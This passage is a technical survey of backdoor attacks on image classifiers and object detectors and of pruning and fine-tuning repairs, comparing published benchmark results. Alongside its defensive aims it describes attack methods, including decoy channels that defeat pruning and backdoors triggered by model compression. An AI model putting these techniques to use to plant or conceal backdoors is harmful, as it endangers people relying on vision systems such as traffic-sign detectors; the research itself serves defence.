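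UBA produces many duplicate and phantom boxes near triggered objects. It trains the detector on triggered objects whose labelled boxes have zero height and width, and Dunnett and colleagues think this causes the extra boxes they saw. Poor localisation and confusion between classes also lower mAP without hiding any objects.

A repair can raise poisoned mAP by removing stray boxes even if the detector still misses the hidden objects. Poisoned mAP can also err in the other direction, because losing one of 80 classes barely changes the average. It suits scene-level attacks better, since they have no single triggered object to track.

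### Triggering one object at a time

Chan and colleagues put triggers on many objects in the same test image, as does the UBA evaluation. In BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues instead make a separate test image for each object. A street scene with a pedestrian, a car and a stop sign becomes three images, each with a trigger on one object, and the researchers check only that object.

Placing the trigger on one object at a time matches the situation that a misclassification or disappearance attack is supposed to exploit, with one sticker on one object in an otherwise normal scene. It also makes clear which sticker caused an error. If every object had a sticker, a pedestrian might go undetected because of the sticker on the car behind. However, the detector must run once per object, which adds up on COCO images with many objects. ASR and TDR also cover only the triggered object, so they would not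 reveal whether a repair that left its detection intact had disturbed the detection of its neighbours.

The size of the test trigger needs the same care. Align, the attack that leaves labels untouched, hid 62% of objects on Faster R-CNN when the test used a trigger of the same fixed size as in training. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to each object, it hid 38%. The rate fell by 23 points on FCOS and 19 on DINO. A researcher who tested a repair only with the scaled trigger would start from a much weaker attack and could mistake some of that weakness for an effect of the repair.

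BadDet+ makes the trigger a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels, and skips objects whose trigger would be smaller than 4 pixels. The reported rates therefore apply only to objects at least 40 pixels on their shorter side, and don't cover the small, distant pedestrians and signs that are already the hardest to detect.

An attack's success also depends on the trigger's position. UBA hid 62% of traffic signs on FCOS when the trigger's position was fixed, averaged over three placements, and 33% when it was random in both training and testing. In *DETOUR*, the conventional patch succeeded 85% of the time in the corner where the detector had learned it, but averaged about 4% across the image. Testing a repair only at other positions would therefore make it look highly effective even if it had done nothing.

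### What to compare clean accuracy with

RmAP, the clean mAP ratio, is a detector's clean mAP after repair divided by its clean mAP before repair. Using a ratio makes results comparable across datasets, since a loss of 3 points is proportionally larger for a detector that starts at 39 than for one that starts at 78. Classifier research uses nearly the same measure. The survey by Dunnett and colleagues divides the loss in accuracy by the accuracy before repair, which equals 1 minus the classifier equivalent of RmAP.

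RmAP compares the repaired detector with the one the attacker trained, whose accuracy the attack may already have reduced. UBA, for example, reduced the clean mAP of its Faster R-CNN from 37.0 to 20.4. A repair that left the mAP at 20.4 would have a perfect RmAP of 1. A repair that raised it to 30 would have an RmAP of 1.47, even though the mAP would still be 19% below the clean detector's.

*BadDet+* uses a similarly named "mAP ratio" with a different denominator. It divides the backdoored detector's clean mAP by that of a clean baseline, so it measures the drop in clean mAP caused by the attack. Multiplying it by RmAP gives the combined effect of attack and repair, which in the example is 0.55 × 1.47 = 0.81.

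A comparison with a clean detector still can't separate the effect of removing the backdoor from the effects that the repair would have on any detector, poisoned or not. For example, fine-tuning on 100 images may reduce accuracy simply because 100 images are few. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers too rarely report how a defence behaves when there is no attack.

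### A twin that was never poisoned

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, October 2026) proposes running every defence on a second model that never had a backdoor. The title refers to the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the weight on the scale. The experiments use image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of very small images.

The second model is a twin of the poisoned one, with the same architecture, training recipe and random seed. Ideally the only difference is that each poisoned image appears in its original form. The toolkit they use, BackdoorBench, doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero, so they give the twin at most ten poisoned images and accept it only if the attack succeeds less than 5% of the time. They then apply the same defence to both models and compute

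reported cost = accuracy of poisoned model before defence − after defence

tare = accuracy of twin before defence − after defence.

The difference between the two is the extra accuracy lost to the defence when the model is poisoned. The table gives their averages, in percentage points of accuracy, over eleven full runs of the experiment with a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10. SAU and I-BAU fine-tune a classifier on deliberately perturbed images.

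| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, seems to improve the poisoned model's performance slightly but lowers that of its clean counterpart by a full point. The loss on the clean model may matter more to a company that isn't sure whether its model has a backdoor, since most of the models it treats could be clean. Another defence, ABL, lowered the clean model's performance by an average of 33 points.

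The poisoned models started about 2 points below their twins, so the negative differences do not mean that removing a backdoor improves a model. Some defences, including plain fine-tuning, bring poorly trained models to roughly the same accuracy wherever they started. A low starting point therefore makes such a defence seem to do little damage to accuracy, or even to improve it.

Xu and colleagues traced one such low starting point to a setting in the toolkit. Training normally lowers the learning rate, the size of each update, towards the end so that the network settles. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, the configuration schedules the first reduction for after training ends. The resulting models are under-trained, and fine-tuning completes their training.

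Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the training schedules of two attacks and changing nothing else. For WaNet, one of the three affected attacks, the tare averaged over three defences went from −1.84 to +0.78 points, so an apparent gain became a loss. For the patch attack, which originally had the proper schedule, it went from +0.50 to −2.08. In all 44 repetitions, the tare was positive with the proper schedule and negative with the one that under-trained the models. Of 48 defence papers they read in full, two had based a claim of no accuracy loss on the under-trained models.

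The loss in performance from a defence also depends on how much clean data the defender has. On a model without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered performance by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. This makes losses hard to compare between papers that assume different amounts of clean data.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Subtracting the same twin's starting accuracy from every defence's result doesn't change how the defences rank against one attack. The remaining difference also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor, because it depends in part on why the poisoned model started lower. Building a twin requires knowing which images are poisoned, so it is a tool for researchers. As a substitute, Xu and colleagues suggest an independently trained clean model, which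 works for defences whose results vary little between training runs.

The work discussed here includes no comparable experiment on detectors, but RmAP has the same weakness as the reported loss of accuracy. In the detector tests by Dunnett and colleagues, some simple repairs had a median RmAP of up to 1.07 on traffic signs. The extra training on clean images may have repaired damage from the attack, or it may have improved a detector that was not yet performing at its best. Running the same repairs on a clean detector would help distinguish between these explanations.

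### The May 2026 repair benchmark

Most of the direct evidence on repairing detectors comes from the benchmark that Dunnett and colleagues published in May 2026 alongside their own adversarial fine-tuning method. The benchmark compares that method with ordinary fine-tuning, pruning, pruning followed by fine-tuning, and FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model towards weights that still perform well when changed slightly.

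| | Main experiments | Further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | FCOS, YOLOv5, DINO | FCOS and DINO on COCO |
| Test images | Pascal VOC, Mapillary traffic signs | COCO, photographs of real signs with physical triggers |
| Clean images for the repair | 500 for Pascal VOC, 100 for traffic signs | half and a quarter of these numbers, 1,000 for COCO |
| Misclassification attacks | BadDet, BadDet+ | BadDet+ on COCO |
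| Disappearance attack | BadDet+ | BadDet+ on COCO |
| Trigger | blue square | five trigger designs on FCOS and DINO |

The benchmark's three detectors cover one-stage and transformer designs but not two-stage ones, so its results can't be compared directly with those for the module reset by Zhang, Liang and Li.

The two misclassification attacks let researchers test a repair on backdoors that often leave the true label in place (BadDet) and on backdoors that replace it (BadDet+). For disappearance attacks, Dunnett and colleagues considered only BadDet+ reliable enough. They placed the trigger at a random position within the object for traffic signs, and at the centre of the bounding box for Pascal VOC, where objects crowd together.

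The clean images amount to about 5% of the training data, but the absolute numbers are more informative because a quarter of the clean traffic-sign set is only about 25 images. Dunnett and colleagues compare their method with the other repairs using the full clean sets, and report results for the halved and quartered sets only for their own method.

They repeated each main experiment with five random selections of clean images. This shows how much a defender's result depends on which images are available, but not how much it would vary if the attacker trained the detector again. Xu and colleagues measured the latter with their eleven repetitions.

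The same group designed the BadDet+ attack, the evaluation protocol and the new repair. Independent replication would therefore be valuable, although the overlap isn't a flaw in itself and the attack is demanding. Both attacks predate the repair, so the benchmark can't show how well the repair would work against an attacker who knows about it. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test classifier defences against such attackers either.

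In the benchmark's summary tables, the overall ASR is a median across detectors and attacks, and two of the three attacks are misclassification attacks. The TDR column covers only misclassification, because for disappearance it would repeat the ASR. A method can therefore have a good overall ASR while doing much worse on disappearance. For one version of the new repair on Pascal VOC, the median ASR was 16% overall and 38% for disappearance alone.

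## How neuron pruning removes backdoors from image classifiers

Neuron pruning switches off the parts of a trained network that appear to carry the backdoor and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers developed it on convolutional image classifiers, in which each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Papers on pruning often call a whole channel a neuron. The defender prunes a channel by setting its filter's weights to zero.

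Pruning can remove a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on a small number of channels that the normal task can do without. A large network has more channels than it needs, and poisoned training can use the spare ones to recognise the trigger. According to the dormant-neuron assumption, these channels barely activate on ordinary images. Later methods instead look for channels that are sensitive to weight changes, because slightly changing the weights of a backdoor channel can make the network output the attacker's label even when the trigger is absent. Both approaches let the defender look for backdoor channels without having the trigger.

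### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a repair method on the dormant-neuron assumption. It is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. The defender works through five steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the mean activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Rank the channels from quietest to most active.
3. Prune the quietest channel, measure accuracy on clean images, and repeat.
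4. Stop when accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit, such as 4 percentage points.
5. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean images to recover the lost accuracy.

A toy layer with six channels shows why pruning can work. Suppose the network only has to tell stop signs from "speed limit 80" signs, and the trigger is a sticker. The table gives each channel's activation on three images.

| Channel | Responds to | Stop sign | Speed-limit sign | Stop sign with sticker | Counts towards |
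|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red surfaces | 4 | 4 | 4 | "stop" |
| 2 | eight-sided outlines | 3 | 0 | 3 | "stop" |
| 3 | round outlines | 0 | 3 | 0 | "speed limit 80" |
| 4 | digits | 0 | 2 | 0 | "speed limit 80" |
| 5 | the sticker | 0 | 0 | 5 | "speed limit 80", doubled |
| 6 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

The clean stop sign scores 7 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit 80". The speed-limit sign scores 4 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit 80", so the network classifies both signs correctly. With the sticker, the stop sign scores 7 for "stop" and 10 for "speed limit 80", so the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign.

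The defender sees only the clean images, on which channels 5 and 6 are inactive. Pruning channel 6 has no effect, but pruning channel 5 removes the backdoor, and the stop sign with the sticker again scores 7 to 0 in favour of "stop". Channel 4 is the next least active, with a mean of 1. Without it, the speed-limit sign scores 4 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit 80". Clean accuracy therefore drops, so the defender restores channel 4 and ends the pruning.

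Liu and colleagues saw the same three phases in real networks. They tested a face recogniser with sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign network with a sticky note. The traffic-sign network was a Faster R-CNN, but they scored it on how accurately it classified signs. The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply only after they pruned 68 to 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer, because so many were dormant.

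| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

This assumption explains why fine-tuning alone failed on the traffic signs. Training changes a channel's weights only if some image activates the channel. Clean images don't activate the backdoor channels, so fine-tuning on them leaves the backdoor intact.

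### When the trigger shares a channel

Now suppose that poisoned training makes channel 4, which also detects digits, respond to the sticker. Its activation is 2 for digits and 10 for the sticker. The stop sign with the sticker again scores 7 to 10. Channel 5 is now as useless as channel 6, so the defender prunes both, but the backdoor remains. Pruning channel 4 would remove the backdoor but would also make the network misread speed-limit signs, so the defender can't prune it without breaking the accuracy limit.

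Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately make normal and backdoor behaviour share channels. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant channels, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so both behaviours have to use the remaining channels. The attacker then restores the dormant channels as decoys. Pruning alone removed the decoys first and had little effect on the backdoor. In the face recogniser, the attack success rate did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%.

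Fine-tuning works better here because clean images activate the shared channels. Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR of the pruning-aware attack to 0% on faces and spoken digits and to 37% on traffic signs.

Clean and backdoor behaviour can also share filters without such an effort. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed filters one at a time from classifiers poisoned with six different attacks, and measured the loss on clean and triggered images. Some filters, which they call hybrid filters, mattered for both, and pruning one always lowers clean accuracy.

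A defence can also limit a shared channel instead of deleting it. In the toy layer, a cap of 3 on channel 4 would leave the response to digits unchanged and cut the sticker's contribution from 10 to 3, so the stop sign would have the higher score, 7 to 3. The MM-BD method learns such caps from clean images. Dunnett and colleagues point out in their survey of classifier defences that MM-BD's published evaluation doesn't report whether the capped model classifies triggered images correctly.

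### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Inactivity on clean images is a crude sign that a channel is part of a backdoor, since many harmless channels are inactive too. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) instead looked for sensitivity to small percentage changes in the weights and biases of trained classifiers. They chose the changes that most harmed performance on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same changes, and most of those errors assigned images to the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger.

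Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this to learn a mask, one number m between 0 and 1 for each channel. It solves

min over m of [ α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ].

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and L is the classification loss on the clean images. δ and ξ are the relative changes to each channel's weights and bias, and neither may exceed ε in size. Wu and Wang set ε to 0.4, so an unmasked channel's weights can range from 60% to 140% of their original values.

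The term weighted by α is the ordinary loss of the masked network, and minimising it keeps clean accuracy high. The term weighted by 1 − α is the loss after the most harmful permitted changes. This loss rises if such changes can make any remaining channel cause errors, so minimising it lowers the masks of those channels. The default α of 0.2 gives this worst-case loss 80% of the weight.

Channel 5 of the original toy layer shows the effect. Suppose an ordinary stop sign gives it a weighted input of 2.0 and its bias is −2.2. The sum is negative, so the network sets the channel's output to zero. The most harmful change multiplies the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6, which makes the sum 2.8 − 1.32 = 1.48. The channel is now active without a sticker and, because it counts double, adds almost 3 points to "speed limit 80". With a mask of 0, the same change multiplies the weights by only 0.4,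 so the sum is 0.8 − 1.32 = −0.52 and the output stays at zero.

The algorithm runs for 2,000 rounds, each with one step that makes the changes more harmful and one that adjusts the mask. A ResNet-18, a common medium-sized classifier, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 channels to mask, which helps explain why a few hundred images can be enough.

The defender then uses the mask to decide which channels to prune. Pruning a fixed share of channels works badly, because the right share depends on the architecture. ResNet-18 lost its backdoor only after Wu and Wang had pruned about 5% of the channels, while the smaller MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy when they pruned more than that. A threshold on the mask value worked better across architectures. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave high accuracy and a low ASR on all four architectures they tried, and they prune every channel whose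 mask value is below 0.2.

Wu and Wang tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images and six attacks. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98% to 1.2%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 21%. Plain fine-tuning at a high learning rate reduced ASR to 3% but lowered accuracy by 7 points.

A more thorough search for harmful changes doesn't always help. Against Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the image, one search step per round left an ASR of 0.5%, while ten steps left 31%. Wu and Wang explain that when the permitted changes are large, a longer search makes so many channels look suspicious that the algorithm can no longer pick out the ones that matter. A defender without the trigger would not notice this failure, because clean accuracy was slightly higher with ten steps.

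### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

ANP is less effective when the attacker trains the backdoor to use features that closely resemble normal ones. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) found that ANP left an ASR of 75% against one such attack, FC, and lowered accuracy by 13 points. The paper's method, RNP, first damages the network's normal abilities and then tracks how the network recovers.

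The defender makes the network unlearn the clean images by training it to increase its loss on them until its accuracy is close to random guessing. Clean images barely activate the backdoor channels, so unlearning mainly damages the normal ones. The damaged network tends to assign every image to the attacker's target class, which lets the defender identify that class.

In the recovery step, the defender freezes the damaged weights and gives each filter a multiplier that starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 1. The defender then trains the multipliers to lower the loss on the same clean images. The multipliers of filters linked to the backdoor fall towards 0.

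The defender returns to the original, undamaged network and prunes filters from the lowest multiplier upward, until pruning more would cause an unacceptable loss of clean accuracy.

Unlearning changes every weight, but recovery must be limited to turning down whole filters. If recovery could also change individual weights, it would reverse the damage without exposing the backdoor. Li and colleagues tested all four combinations, and only weight-level unlearning followed by filter-level recovery removed the backdoor features throughout the network. Skipping the unlearning left the attack success rate high. Dunnett and colleagues are less convinced by the explanation, because the evidence that unlearning spares the backdoor is largely a few pictures of feature maps.

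With 500 clean images, RNP reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 5%, while accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. ANP reduced the average success rate to 14% and Fine-Pruning to 56%. The FC attack succeeded 1.8% of the time after RNP. For every attack, RNP pruned fewer filters than ANP, removing between 28 and 155.

Li and colleagues report several failures of RNP. It has difficulty when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the training images or less, because the backdoor is then harder to separate from normal features. On compact networks such as EfficientNet, it can't remove the backdoor without losing too much accuracy. More clean data can also make RNP perform worse. For two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% when the defender used 5,000 clean images for unlearning instead of a few hundred, probably because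 RNP then prunes normal filters by mistake.

### Scores, masks and pruning without data

Fine-Pruning is a score-based method, which uses a formula to compute one number per channel and prunes the channels at one end of the ranking. ANP and RNP are mask-based methods, which find the mask by optimisation and so account for how channels work together. Score-based methods need less computation and have fewer settings to tune, but their effectiveness depends on the formula.

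*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) scores each channel using batch normalisation, a common component that rescales channels and stores each one's mean and variance from training. If the training data contained triggers, the stored values for a backdoor channel reflect a mixture of clean and triggered images. The defender measures the mean and variance again on clean images alone, then computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two distributions differ. The defender prunes a channel if its divergence is more than a set number of standard deviations above the mean for its layer (three on CIFAR-10).

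The batch-normalisation score succeeded in two cases where ANP failed. Against an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one, ANP left an ASR of 86% and the batch-normalisation score left 0.7%. Against WaNet, which slightly warps the image, the figures were 87% and 0.01% on the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset. Ten clean images were enough for three attacks on CIFAR-10. But the method needs the stored statistics to reflect poisoned training data. A backdoor planted by editing weights directly may not leave that trace, and Zheng and colleagues did not test such attacks.

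Some methods use no images. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) scores each filter by the largest singular value of its weights, which is an upper bound on how much the filter can amplify a change in its input. It then prunes filters that score far above the average for their layer. In their survey, Dunnett and colleagues raise the basic objection that most filters respond to the trigger to some degree and don't form two separate groups that a threshold could divide.

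*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the clean images with random noise. Its method, OTBR, unlearns on noise with random labels and prunes the channels whose weights change most. Pruning alone can greatly reduce accuracy, which fell to 41% on CIFAR-10 against SSBA, an attack with a different invisible trigger for each image. OTBR therefore aligns the pruned network with the original, pairing channels so that the total difference between matched channels is as small as possible, and takes a weighted average of the two networks. This raised accuracy to 85%, but it also raised the ASR from almost zero to 10% because averaging brings back some of the backdoored weights.

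Lin and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attack success rate ends below 20% and accuracy falls by less than 10 points. OTBR succeeded in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, but CLP succeeded in only two. Among older methods with access to 5% of the clean data, Fine-Pruning succeeded in 8, ANP in 10 and RNP in 7. On Tiny-ImageNet, RNP removed every backdoor but cut average accuracy from 56% to 28%.

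### How far the published results agree

These papers often test the same defences against the same attacks, so their figures can be compared. BadNets, the simplest attack, pastes a small patch onto the image. The table gives the percentage ASR on CIFAR-10 after each defence. All six papers used a version of ResNet-18.

| Tested by | Year | Clean data | Fine-Pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
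| Wu and Wang | 2021 | 1% | 5.3 | 0.5 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2022 | 1% | 3.0 | 3.5 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 2023 | 1% | 15.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | 1% | 25.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | 5% | 57.1 | 5.9 | 25.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | 1% | 4.0 | – | 0.8 |

Fine-Pruning's result ranges from 3 to 57%, and the highest figure comes from the test with the most clean data. Differences in training, in how the researchers tuned each defence, and in when they stopped pruning probably account for much of this variation. The spread is even wider for DFST, an attack that hides the trigger in the style of the image. RNP left an ASR of 5% in its own paper, 26% in the 2024 comparison and almost 100% in the 2026 one.

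In each paper, the newest method has the best average. This is of little help in choosing a defence, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its competitors. When Dunnett and colleagues tested defences under common conditions for their survey, most of the newer ones were not substantially better overall than two early methods. Reported accuracy losses also have problems, which can be exposed by comparing the defended model with an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned.

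The amount of poisoned data also affects how well pruning works. A 2024 paper by Li and colleagues introduces MNP, a mask-based method that targets filters whose weights are larger than their usefulness for clean images would explain. When 2,500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned with BadNets, MNP lowered the ASR to 0.4%. With 250 poisoned images, it lowered the ASR only to 10%, and accuracy fell by almost 7 points. Against the all-to-all version with the same number of poisoned images, the ASR fell only from 64% to 44%. Most papers use a default poisoning rate of 10%, so their results may overstate how well the defences work against attackers who poison fewer images.

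### Logit-Margin Repulsion and backdoors that compression activates

Newer attacks exploit the common practice of compressing networks before use, for example by quantising the weights (storing them with fewer bits) or pruning channels to save computing time. A network with a conditional backdoor behaves normally until someone compresses it. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested one whose attack success rate (ASR) was 0.4% in the original network and almost 100% after ordinary pruning removed half of the network. Defenders who look for active backdoor channels in the original network will therefore find little evidence of such an attack.

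Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) works on the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. It starts by unlearning on clean images, as RNP does, and takes the class that the damaged network favours as the suspected target c. It then retrains the original network with three losses:

- The ordinary classification loss, but only on images that don't belong to class c.
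- A repulsion loss, max(0, z(c) − z(best other) + 3), also on images outside class c. It is zero only when the score z(c) is at least 3 points below the best score of any other class.
- A stabilising loss, max(0, z(best wrong) − z(true) + 0.5), which keeps the true class slightly ahead of its closest rival.

The repulsion loss creates a safety margin. In the toy example, a trigger that adds 10 points to "speed limit 80" overcomes a lead of 7 points but would not overcome a lead of 12. Although the retraining uses no triggers, the larger margin on clean images also made it harder for triggers to change the classifier's prediction.

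LMR prunes after the retraining, and only in the final linear layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. It compares the weights that connect each feature to class c before and after the retraining, and removes the features whose weights changed most. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning then restores accuracy on class c, while the removed connections stay at zero so that the backdoor can't return through them. Most triggered images are already classified correctly before pruning, so pruning in LMR is a precaution against the backdoor returning, whereas in ANP it is the entire repair.

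LMR can run on both convolutional networks and vision transformers because both end in a linear layer. The table shows results for convolutional networks with 1% clean data, averaged over the attacks.

| Test | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine ordinary attacks | 96.8 | 0.5 | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| ImageNet, seven ordinary attacks | 94.2 | 0.7 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
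| CIFAR-10, three conditional attacks | 99.8 | 0.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, LMR lowered the ASR from 99.8% to 0.9% and accuracy from 94.3% to 92.6%. Yang and colleagues state that 0.1% of the clean data is enough. To support this, they tested two attacks on a ResNet-18, and the ASR fell to about 0.5% with as few as ten images. Their main comparisons, however, all use 1% of the clean data.

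Fine-Pruning and RNP were much less reliable against conditional attacks, leaving average ASRs of 59% and 30%. MNP left only 2%, though it reduced accuracy by 4 points. MNP also came second on the ordinary CIFAR-10 attacks, with an average ASR of 3.4%, so LMR's lead over the best earlier method is much smaller than its lead over the classic ones.

LMR depends on identifying one target class, because the repulsion loss lowers only that class's score. All-to-all attacks have no single target class, and neither do backdoors designed to suppress the correct answer without substituting a particular wrong one.

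## What pruning and fine-tuning do to a backdoored detector

A defender who has the weights of a suspect detector and a few hundred clean images will probably start with pruning or fine-tuning, because both are simple and have worked on classifiers. Five studies published between 2022 and 2026 tried them on detectors with planted backdoors. Pruning either left the backdoor in place or ruined the detector. Fine-tuning mostly kept the detector accurate but at best only weakened the backdoor.

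### Which layers to prune

Fine-Pruning ranks the channels of a classifier's last convolutional layer, which carries everything the classifier has extracted from the image. Most convolutional detectors have no single layer like this. Their backbone, usually pretrained to classify images, extracts features in several stages at decreasing resolution. A feature pyramid then combines the maps from several stages into a fine grid for small objects and coarser grids for large ones. The head predicts class scores and boxes from each level of the pyramid.

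If the defender prunes only the last layer of the backbone, a trigger feature that an earlier stage picks up can still reach the head, because the earlier stages have their own connections to the pyramid. Small triggers make this likely. The triggers in *BadDet+* are 4 to 24 pixels wide. In a typical pyramid, the grid cells are 8 pixels wide at the finest level and 32 at the level of the backbone's last stage, so a 24-pixel trigger spans three cells at the finest level but less than one at the last stage's level.

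*DETOUR* points out that in DETR, the trigger's size also affects which level of features processes it. A patch learned at a width of 50 pixels succeeded 87% of the time at that width and noticeably less often at others. An attacker who wants the trigger to work at any distance therefore trains with many sizes, and the defender may have to remove the response from several levels.

Pruning the head would cover all of these routes, but the head has few redundant channels. FCOS and RetinaNet each apply one small head, with 256 channels per layer, to every level of the pyramid, and its final layer computes the scores of all 80 COCO classes from those 256 channels. Removing one channel can therefore change the scores of both a bus in the foreground and a distant traffic light. Logit-Margin Repulsion limits such damage in classifiers by cutting only the connections to the suspected target class,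 but a disappearance attack has no target class.

There is little evidence on which part of a detector carries the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues tested their adversarial fine-tuning with the backbone trained and with it frozen. YOLOv5 lost much more of its backdoor when the backbone was frozen, FCOS improved modestly, and DINO's attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed. A repair can therefore work by changing only the later layers, but this doesn't show where the backdoor is, because a head can learn to ignore a trigger feature that the backbone still computes.

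Ranking channels by their mean activation may also work less well on detectors. In an image for a classifier, the object often fills much of the frame, but a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high covers only 0.7% of a 1000 by 600 pixel image. A channel with an activation of 5 on the pedestrian and 0 elsewhere averages 0.03 over the whole image. A channel with a useless response of 0.1 to tarmac averages 0.05 if road fills half the image, so the defender would prune the pedestrian channel first. This effect would make clean accuracy fall early, but none of the five studies tested for it.

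Detectors also tolerate less damage than classifiers because they compare each score with a fixed threshold. If pruning lowers the raw score of a pedestrian candidate from 1 to −0.5, its confidence drops from 0.73 to 0.38, and at a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses the pedestrian. Lowering all of a classifier's scores equally would not change its prediction, since it returns the class with the highest score.

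### Attention layers

DINO and other DETR-type detectors have a convolutional backbone, which a defender can prune in the usual way. But their boxes come from a transformer, whose attention layers have no filters that each detect one pattern. An attention layer represents every position in the image as a list of numbers, compares these lists, and mixes information between positions that match. The mixing weights at each position always add up to 1, so an attention layer is never inactive on clean images, as a channel can be. The transformer's feed-forward layers do have hidden units that a defender could switch off one by one, but these units perform only part of the transformer's computation.

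Dunnett and colleagues did not test pruning in *BadDet+*, arguing that existing methods suit convolutional classifiers and that a fair test on detectors would need careful re-implementation. Their May 2026 benchmark does include Fine-Pruning, with DINO among the detectors, but they still describe pruning attention as an open problem.

The batch-normalisation pruning score fails on DETR because it relies on statistics that the network stored during poisoned training. DETR's training procedure freezes the backbone's statistics at values from ordinary image classification, so they don't reflect the poisoned data. Its transformer layers use another kind of normalisation, which stores no statistics.

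### Why clean images barely reach the trigger

Fine-tuning does not require the defender to choose which channels to prune. But each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error in the output and the activity of the weight's input. As in classifiers, a weight whose input is inactive on every clean image therefore does not change.

The theoretical part of *BadDet+* makes the assumption behind this explicit. Dunnett and colleagues write the features of a candidate box as

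h(x) = h_clean(x) + m · t(x),

where m is 1 if the object carries the trigger and 0 otherwise, and t is the trigger's own contribution. With fixed features and a simple linear head, they show that an attacker can suppress the true class on triggered objects and leave clean predictions almost unchanged. The same algebra works against the defender. On clean images m is 0, so the gradient contains only clean features, and training on those images leaves the weights on t alone.

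Suppose the detector computes the raw "person" score of a candidate as

z = 2p − 5t − 2,

where p measures the evidence for a pedestrian and t the presence of the trigger. A clean pedestrian with p = 2 has z = 2 and a confidence of 0.88. With the trigger, t = 1, z falls to −3 and the confidence to 0.05. One training step on the clean pedestrian, at a learning rate of 0.1, raises the weight on p from 2 to 2.024 and leaves the −5 untouched.

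To raise the triggered pedestrian's confidence back to 0.5 in this way, the weight on p would have to reach 3.5. The clean pedestrian would then have a confidence of 0.993, but its error would become too small to cause much further change long before that point.

Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would gradually move the −5 toward zero. With the settings Lu and colleagues used to train Faster R-CNN, a thousand steps would shrink an otherwise unused weight by about 2%.

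Taken literally, this account makes pruning look easy, since Fine-Pruning removes exactly those channels that are silent on clean images. But a backdoor can escape both methods if it uses active channels in an unusual combination. Take two channels, a and b, that always have equal activations on clean images, and let

z = −a + 3b − 1.

A clean pedestrian with a = b = 2 has z = 3 and a confidence of 0.95. The trigger shifts the activations to a = 4 and b = 0, which gives z = −5, and the detector misses the pedestrian. Neither channel is dormant, so ranking channels by activation wouldn't single out either for pruning. Pruning them wouldn't help anyway, because without channel a the triggered pedestrian is still missed, with z = −1, and without channel b the detector misses clean pedestrians too.

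Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't help much either. The backdoor depends on the difference between the two channels, but clean images activate both equally, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. The detector would find the triggered pedestrian again only after both weights had risen by 1.25, when the clean pedestrian's score would be 8.

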